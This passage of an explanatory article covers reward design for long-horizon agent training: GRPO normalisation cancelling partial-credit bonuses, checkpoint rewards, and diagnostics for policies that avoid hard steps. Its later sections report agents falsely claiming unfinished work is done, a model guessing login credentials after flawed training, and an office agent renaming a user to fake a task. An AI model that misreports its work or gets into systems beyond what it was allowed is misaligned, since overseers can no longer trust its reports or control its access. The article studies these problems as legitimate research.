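When Wang removed the division from one collapsed run and continued it for 50 updates, the success rate stayed at zero. Gradually reducing the weight to zero also failed, because performance began to fall while the weight was still about 0.068. A run that withdrew the bonus quickly, before performance fell, ended at 40.1 percent. These runs support the earlier warning about withdrawing partial credit gradually under GRPO, and suggest that the policy may be beyond recovery by the time the weight reaches zero.

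The problem can arise whenever the task rewards in a group vary less than the bonus does, even if some attempts succeed. In WebShop, an online shopping simulation with graded scores, the bonus reduced success from 60.4 to 1.0 percent, and removing the division by each group's standard deviation brought it back to 59.4 percent. Three other training methods that don't use this division also avoided the collapse.

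Most of these variants were run only once, and all the main comparisons used the Qwen3 model family. But the collapse occurred at three model sizes, and Wang registered many of the predictions before the runs finished.

### What carries over to progress rewards

The bonus in these experiments rewarded the model for predicting observations. The model could earn it without doing any of the chore, so the complete collapse doesn't show what a reward for task progress would do. The random bonus in the table supports this distinction. It hurt performance badly but didn't cause the same collapse, because the model had no way to learn to earn it.

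The cancellation carries over because the algebra does not depend on what the bonus measures. *Tev* acknowledges this and considers it safe in its case because its score measures exact progress towards a known correct result. But even an accurate progress score can discourage a risky step, as the following calculation shows.

Suppose an agent has reached progress of 0.69. It can stop there, or try a step that completes the task with probability p and otherwise damages its tables and lowers its progress to 0.26. Under *Tev*'s reward, stopping earns 0.1725, success earns 1.25 and a failed try earns 0.065. By the break-even formula, trying earns more on average when p is above 9 percent.

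Suppose a group has four attempts, two that stop and two that try the step, and advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. When both tries fail, stopping gets an advantage of +1 and trying gets −1. If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.15, this happens in 72 percent of groups. When one try succeeds, the two tries average only +0.50. The frequent failures therefore outweigh the rare successes, and training discourages trying even though it earns more reward on average than stopping.

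| | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying earns more on average if p is above | 9% | 0.1% |
| Training with the division favors trying if p is above | 38% | 37% |

Cutting the weight to a hundredth barely changes the incentive to stop in training, although it nearly eliminates that incentive in the stated reward. Larger groups weaken the incentive in training because they more often contain a success. With 24 attempts per group, the number *Tev* uses, and a weight of 0.25, the threshold falls to about 16 percent if the agent continues in half of the attempts. Without the division, the threshold is 9 percent for any group size, which matches the stated reward.

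It isn't entirely clear whether *Tev*'s own runs had this problem. Its general formula divides by the standard deviation, but its description of the training runs mentions only subtracting the group's average at each turn. If the trainer did only that, the weight of 0.25 kept its effect.

The example also depends on a failed attempt destroying earlier work. An agent working on files can often avoid this by copying them first. If it restores the copy after a failure, it stays at 0.69 and loses nothing by trying.

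A less drastic change than removing the division is to keep the standard deviation from becoming very small. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding two imaginary rewards, 0 and 1, to every group before calculating its mean and standard deviation. With a weight of 0.25, the advantages of the four failures above become −0.59, −0.44, −0.29 and −0.15. With a weight of 0.0025 they are all close to −0.45, so the weight matters again. But every failure now has a negative advantage, so training makes the model less likely to repeat whatever it tried.

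Hu and colleagues developed the method for agents that operate phones, whose attempts often earn identical rewards. The imaginary rewards alone raised success from 78.3 to 79.3 percent on screens where the agent should have gone back or stopped, but success fell from 64.4 to 63.8 percent on ordinary screens. The experiment did not test whether the method prevents a progress bonus from dominating training.

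### Checkpoints that pay as much as finishing

*Tev* relies on a program that is given the correct result of each task in advance, and most environments don't come with one. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) has a language model create the tasks and their checkpoints instead. This model, the *proposer*, explores an environment, does something there and describes the result as a task. It saves the final state as the target and can save intermediate states as checkpoints. A second model, the *solver*, then attempts the task. Its reward is 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise the fraction of checkpoints it reached.

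A checkpoint still counts if the solver later undoes the work, so L in the break-even formula is zero.

However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attempt that reaches every checkpoint earns 1, the same as a success. One of their examples asks the solver to create a music playlist and add four named songs. The proposer had saved three checkpoints: logging in, looking through the user's music, and creating the empty playlist. A solver that reaches all three gets full reward without adding any songs. Logging in alone earns a third of the reward, even though the proposer was instructed not to count such setup steps.

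If a group contains two attempts that finish this task and two that stop at the empty playlist, all four get an advantage of zero. Training then does not favor finishing, and any penalty for extra steps would favor stopping. Counting completion as one more checkpoint would fix this. The solver would earn 3/4 for the empty playlist and 1 for the full one, so adding the songs would always raise the reward.

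The proposer's reward could make the problem worse. The proposer earns up to 1 for a task that the solver completes about half the time, plus 0.3 for each checkpoint that isn't a duplicate. Three trivial checkpoints therefore add almost as much reward as a task of ideal difficulty. Liu and colleagues looked for this kind of padding but found that, overall, a larger share of the proposer's steps contributed to the final task with checkpoints than without them.

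Despite the flaw, the solver completed more tasks. The results below use the benchmarks' own tests of full success, so partial completion doesn't count.

| Benchmark | Without checkpoints | With checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 65.7% | 84.3% |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 24.7% | 42.9% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 45.8% | 59.7% |

These gains are much larger than *Tev*'s, but they can't all be credited to the solver's reward. Adding checkpoints also changed which tasks the proposer created, and Liu and colleagues say the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. On AppWorld, the share of attempts that earned nothing ended near 22 percent with checkpoints and 39 percent without. Some of that difference is automatic, since a solver that only logs in may no longer score zero. More encouragingly, the benefit on AppWorld was concentrated in the most complex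 tasks, where a solver has the most opportunities to stop partway.

### Helping with the hard step instead

When every attempt in a group fails, a trainer can also show the model how to get past the difficult step. Qu and colleagues did this for mathematics by supplying the beginning of a solution. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) supplied a short piece from the middle.

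Their method starts with one of the failed attempts, chosen at random. A stronger model reads it along with the final test results and picks a point from which to try something different. From there it writes three continuations, each limited to about 30 percent of the length of an average attempt. The model in training then tries three times to finish the task from the end of each continuation, and its success rate is that continuation's score. Finally, the model trains to imitate the continuations from which it succeeded at least once, with more weight on those that worked more often.

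In one example, the model had to fix a crash that occurred when a program saved an empty array. Its failed attempt fixed the reported case but not the underlying function. The model then tried three times from each of the three alternatives. It never succeeded from the first, succeeded once from the second and succeeded all three times from the third. The trainer discarded the first alternative and gave the second a weight of 0.12 and the third a weight of 0.88.

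(A version of the earlier cancellation appears here too. The method divides by the standard deviation of the scores before calculating the weights, so two alternatives with success rates of 1/3 and 2/3 would also get 0.12 and 0.88.)

This approach gives no partial credit, so it does not reward stopping after the easy part. An alternative counts only if it leads to a completed task. The approach also suits a model that can do most of the task but fails at one step.

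On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 25.7 percent of problems after this training and 15.9 percent after GRPO alone. A stronger 9-billion-parameter model gained less, from 58.4 to 61.2 percent. The smaller model learned to solve 18.9 percent of the training tasks it had initially failed, compared with 8.1 percent with GRPO alone and 15.9 percent with a method that imitates the stronger model's complete solutions.

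Short pieces of help worked better than long ones. When Hou and colleagues had the stronger model finish the tasks and trained the smaller model on everything it wrote, the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 22.3 percent. Very short pieces did even worse, at 18.2 percent, because they often ended before the difficulty was over.

The method mainly requires a helper more capable than the model being trained. The one in these experiments had 122 billion parameters and produced a successful alternative in only 31 percent of its attempts. A laboratory training its strongest model may have no such helper, although it could ask people to write the missing step. The trainer must also be able to restart a task from the middle, which is easy with saved files but may be impossible with a live website. Hou and colleagues did not compare their method with a progress reward, so it is unclear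 which works better for the same amount of computation.

### Choosing a reward for long tasks

The safest starting point is a reward for changes in progress, plus a completion reward large enough that no failed attempt can score as high as a success. If later parts depend on earlier ones, the prerequisite rule keeps an agent from skipping a hard part and still earning credit for the parts that depend on it. Designers should test the score on deliberately incomplete solutions, including one that does every easy part and nothing else.

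When using GRPO with partial credit, the trainer should subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The weight on partial credit then works as intended, but it has to be chosen with more care. With a weight of 0.05, a failed attempt that makes 0.3 more progress than the group's average gets an advantage of only 0.015, while a lone success in a group of eight gets about 0.9, so learning from groups where every attempt fails would be slow. A weight of 0.25 makes the progress signal five times as large, but it can favor a policy whose pass rate is up to 20 points lower. It makes sense to start with the larger weight and reduce it once successes become common, since without the division a reduction takes effect immediately.

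When a step could damage earlier work, the designer can save the workspace first and let the agent restore it. This removes the loss without rewarding the agent for work that no longer exists. It doesn't suit actions that have consequences outside the workspace, such as sending a payment, where the agent should risk losing reward.

If no reliable measure of progress exists, discarding groups in which every attempt fails is better than giving those attempts a bonus that the model can earn without doing the task. If a stronger model or a person can demonstrate the missing step, providing a short demonstration is better than discarding the group.

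## Checking whether a trained policy avoids the hard part

A rising average reward doesn't show that a policy is finishing more tasks, because the average also rises when the policy collects more credit for unfinished ones. Knox and colleagues' checks can catch some bad rewards before training starts. The six checks below are for use on a policy during or after training.

The parcel robot in this example earns 1 for a delivery, 0.3 for ending an episode at the edge of the gap and 0 for a fall. At three points in training, the designer pauses the updates and runs the policy for 1,000 episodes. All the numbers are invented.

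| | After 100 updates | After 500 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Reaches the edge | 400 | 700 | 950 |
| Jumps | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Delivers the parcel | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Ends before reaching the edge | 600 | 300 | 50 |
| Ends standing at the edge | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| Ends in the gap | 240 | 240 | 40 |

### 1. Plot reward and completion separately

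Mean reward triples over the run, while deliveries fall from 60 to 10. The policy is giving up completed tasks for partial credit. If both numbers had risen, avoidance probably wouldn't be the main problem.

Between 100 and 500 updates, reward doubles while deliveries stay level. This is harder to interpret, because the policy may just be learning the early part of the task first.

### 2. Count arrivals, attempts and completions

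For each subtask, the designer should record how often the policy reaches, tries and completes it. After 100 updates, the robot jumps in 75 percent of the episodes in which it reaches the edge. This falls to 43 percent after 500 updates and 5 percent after 1,000. When it jumps, it delivers the parcel 20 percent of the time at all three points, so it hasn't become worse at jumping. The avoidance is already visible after 500 updates, when the number of deliveries has not yet changed.

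If the robot had kept jumping but rarely landed, the problem would be a lack of skill. If it rarely reached the edge, the designer should look at an earlier subtask. Recording the time left on arrival also helps, since a robot that arrives with one second left isn't really avoiding the jump.

The designer needs to define an attempt so that an easier action can't count as one. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) tested language-model agents on office work in a simulated software company. One agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to question in the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match. A program that only looked for a message to someone with that name would have counted a message to the renamed user as an attempt.

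### 3. Look at where episodes end

After 1,000 updates, 900 of the 1,000 episodes end at the edge of the gap. When endings cluster just before one step, that step is the most likely problem. Endings scattered along the route suggest a more general weakness.

It also helps to check how an episode ends. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated environments, records separately whether an agent has reached the goal and whether it reports that it has finished. The study then gives two error rates: how often agents report finishing when the goal is unmet, and how often they fail to report it when the goal is met. An agent that makes the second error has done the hard part but has trouble stopping.

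Discarding attempts based on how they end can hide a policy's avoidance of the hard part. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, discards and reruns any attempt that reaches its five-hour limit. A designer who did the same would lose the evidence that a policy stalls until time runs out.

### 4. Make the policy attempt the step

The designer can force the robot to attempt the jump by having a program choose the first few actions and then return control to the policy. The designer can compare the success rate of these forced jumps with the break-even probability, which is 0.3 under this reward. Starting the robot at the edge is not enough, because a policy that has learned to stand still will stand still there too.

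- If the robot lands 2 percent of the time, it mostly lacks the skill. It needs practice or demonstrations as well as a better incentive.
- If it lands 20 percent of the time, a jump earns 0.2 on average and standing still earns 0.3. The reward is enough to explain the avoidance.
- If it lands 60 percent of the time, the stated reward favours jumping, so the cause probably lies in how training used that reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have discouraged the jump, or the robot may have given up while it was still a beginner.

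Forced jumps also give a more precise estimate. Ten successes in 50 voluntary jumps are consistent with a true success rate of about 11 to 33 percent, a range that includes the break-even probability. With 1,000 forced jumps, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. But a robot that hasn't jumped for hundreds of updates may have lost the ability, so the designer should run the same test on the policy saved after 100 updates.

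If the policy is a language model, the designer can check whether it is able to do the hard part by telling it to continue. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-max was given a research project. It wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for the next instruction and stopped after four turns (about 65 seconds) without writing any experiment code. If it had completed the project when told to continue, that would have ruled out inability. It still wouldn't have shown that a reward had taught the model to stop, because the model may have treated the task as a conversation. The benchmark gave the run a score of 0, so its own scoring offered no incentive to stop early.

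### 5. Change the reward and continue training

Changing the reward has no effect on a policy that is no longer learning, so the designer has to continue training from two copies of the same saved policy, one with the old reward and one with a new reward. In the example, the new reward could let the robot keep its 0.3 after a fall, which lowers the break-even probability to zero. Suppose jumps rise to 800 per 1,000 episodes with the new reward and stay near 50 with the old one. If other random seeds give the same result, that is strong evidence that the loss of credit caused the avoidance.

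If jumps don't increase, the reward may still have caused the robot to avoid jumping. A policy that hardly ever jumps produces little data showing that jumping now earns more reward, and Wang's collapsed agents stayed at zero even after the fault in their training was fixed. Starting from the policy saved after 100 updates is a fairer test. With GRPO, the designer should change whether the robot keeps the credit, not just how large the credit is, since halving it may make no difference.

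### 6. Grade with a check that training did not use

Suppose the training program counts a delivery whenever the robot comes within a metre of the door. A scale on the doorstep might register only six parcels for every ten deliveries the program counts. If this gap widens during training, the policy is learning to raise the count instead of delivering parcels.

The final test should also include situations that the designer didn't use while adjusting the reward, such as wider gaps and longer corridors.

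### What happens when experts tune rewards by trial and error

A designer who keeps changing the reward until these checks look good can end up with a reward that works only under the test conditions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts how they had designed their latest reward, and 92 percent had used trial and error.

The researchers then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a simple game. The game is played on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Drinking is therefore an easy subtask, but walking to the food is hazardous because the agent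 may become thirsty on the way.

Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. The algorithms could learn from the true score alone, but 97 percent of participants added other rewards. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether its true score matched that of the best policy for the game. 83 percent of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent passed when they were as far apart as possible.

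One reward that failed gave the agent 1 point for each step on which it was neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 points when it was hungry but not thirsty, and subtracted 1 point when it was both. Even so, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. The distance to the food helps explain why a reward can work in one layout and fail in another. On the smaller of the two grids, the walk to the food takes between 3 and 9 steps. The agent completes 3 steps without becoming thirsty about 73 percent of the time, but 9 steps only 39 percent of the time.

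Most participants (83 percent) judged how good each condition was on its own. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, and knowing this did not guarantee a good reward function. One participant warned that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty would keep it at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that condition. The function failed when the food was far away.

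Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to the algorithm they were using. The researchers looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout. For 15 of them (68 percent), with at least one of three standard algorithms, a discarded reward kept the agent fed for at least four more steps per episode than the final one did. In one case, the discarded reward kept the agent fed for 138,092 steps of training, and the final one for 1,031.

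A larger experiment without participants compared 5,196 rewards under different settings of one algorithm. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). With one reward, the agent was fed for about 94,300 of 400,000 training steps at 0.8, but only about 12,600 at 0.99.

These results come from one small game, so the percentages may not apply to larger tasks. But the mistakes occurred even though the game had only four reward values to set. A designer who has tuned a reward should repeat the count of attempts with other layouts, discount factors and random seeds before trusting the reward.

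### How benchmarks can hide avoidance

Benchmarks for language-model agents often give partial credit too. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues for this because an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks is better than one that completes one, although both fail the task. That is a good reason to measure partial progress, but the score doesn't show whether the two missing subtasks are always the hardest.

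*TheAgentCompany* divides each task into checkpoints worth a certain number of points. The full completion score S_full is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The partial completion score is

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full.

As with *Tev*'s reward, a failed attempt can't score higher than a success on the same task, but over many tasks an agent that avoids the hard part can still outscore one that completes more of them. Suppose one agent completes 30 of 100 tasks and earns a quarter of the points on the rest, for an average partial score of about 39 percent. Another completes only 10 but does everything on the other 90 except a final checkpoint worth a fifth of the points, and it averages 46 percent.

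Reporting both scores shows this difference. The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully completed 30.3 percent of tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3 percent. The formula implies that it earned about 26 percent of the available points on the tasks it failed, so it usually wasn't one step from finishing.

Checkpoints can also reward doing nothing. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on Mac computers, some checkpoints verify that the agent hasn't damaged existing files, so an agent that never completes a task still gets a small score. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) reports that agents pass 52 to 66 percent of the checks on research tasks they fail, and takes this as a sign that they fail because of a single check. The average doesn't establish that, since agents still miss between a third and a half of the checks.

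Current benchmarks mostly guard against misleading partial scores by keeping full completion separate:

- *sudo L7* calculates a score with partial credit, but ranks models only by the share of attempts that meet every essential requirement.
- *Bank-World* (2026), which tests banking work, reports the average score and the full-pass rate side by side. Failing a mandatory requirement reduces the score to zero.
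- *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on websites, uses a prerequisite rule like *Tev*'s. Its partial score never affects the success rate.
- *ClawForge* (2026) calculates a strict pass rate and a partial score from the same checks on command-line tasks, and uses the partial score to tell near misses from early breakdowns.

Not all benchmarks set a pass mark. *AgentTime* (2026) lists the scoring rules of several benchmarks and reports that OSWorld 2.0 counts a task as complete only if the agent meets every checkpoint, while PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate research papers, has no pass mark.

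To detect avoidance, a designer needs a record of the agent's actions, because neither kind of score shows whether the agent attempted the checks it failed. If two agents both pass 60 percent of the checks, only one of them may have attempted the rest.

### Models that stop early

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) measured early stopping on 104 tasks that required an agent to write a whole software project. It counted an agent as stopping early if the agent declared itself finished within 100 turns. Qwen3-Thinking did this on 49.0 percent of tasks, GPT-5 on 13.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 on none. GPT-5's more common failure was never declaring itself finished, which happened on 84.5 percent of tasks.

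The paper suggests that Qwen3-Thinking stops because it is overconfident, concluding in its reasoning that it has checked the work. An incentive to stop could produce the same behaviour, and the stopping rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Telling the model to continue would show whether it could have done more, but only a training experiment could show whether its reward had trained it to stop.

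Coding agents often keep working after they have solved the task. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that in successful attempts to fix software, a median of 35 to 60 percent of the steps in its main settings came after the agent had already produced a correct fix. Agents spent most of those extra steps checking their work. This is evidence against a general tendency to stop as soon as possible, but we can infer little from it about tasks the agents couldn't solve.

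### Unfinished work reported as finished

A model can also stop early and claim that it has finished. If the person or program that assigns the reward accepts the claim, the model gets the same reward for avoiding the hard part as for completing the task. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tests for this by hiding the verifier's verdict from agents that control a robot and comparing each agent's claim with the result. It counts missing claims separately, because an agent may run out of time before saying whether it thinks it succeeded.

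Severe cases appear to be uncommon in real use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to search records of coding sessions for false or inflated reports of success. It found severe cases in 1.8 percent of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1 percent of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. A case counted as severe if the deception was blatant or had serious consequences, so these figures leave out milder exaggeration.

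OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as claims to have run tests that the model never ran. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed the grading used in reinforcement learning between the two models, but it also changed much else, including the data for the first stage of training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new grading.

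Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comes closer, because it examines episodes from reinforcement learning itself. On environments the models shared, a classifier flagged 0.59 percent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1 because the final report clearly contradicted what the model had done. Anthropic also measured how often cheating earned reward, but it gives no such figure for false reports. The rates therefore show that false reports occurred during training, but they don't show that training encouraged them.

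The post *why do models task game* tests a similar temptation. In one task, a model must make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without spoiling its appearance, but it can mark the work as ready even if it hasn't met these requirements. Rates of bad behaviour were correlated across tasks. The post suggests this may reflect a general tendency in some models or a shared cause, such as their developers' priorities.

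The clearest link to reward in these system cards concerns a different shortcut. Some of Anthropic's training environments showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one or finding another way in. In a later test without that flaw, Mythos 5.1 and the other Claude models tried to guess the login details in every attempt. Anthropic identified both the behaviour and the reward that encouraged it, but the cards lack a comparison with a model trained without the affected environments, which Anthropic has removed from future runs.
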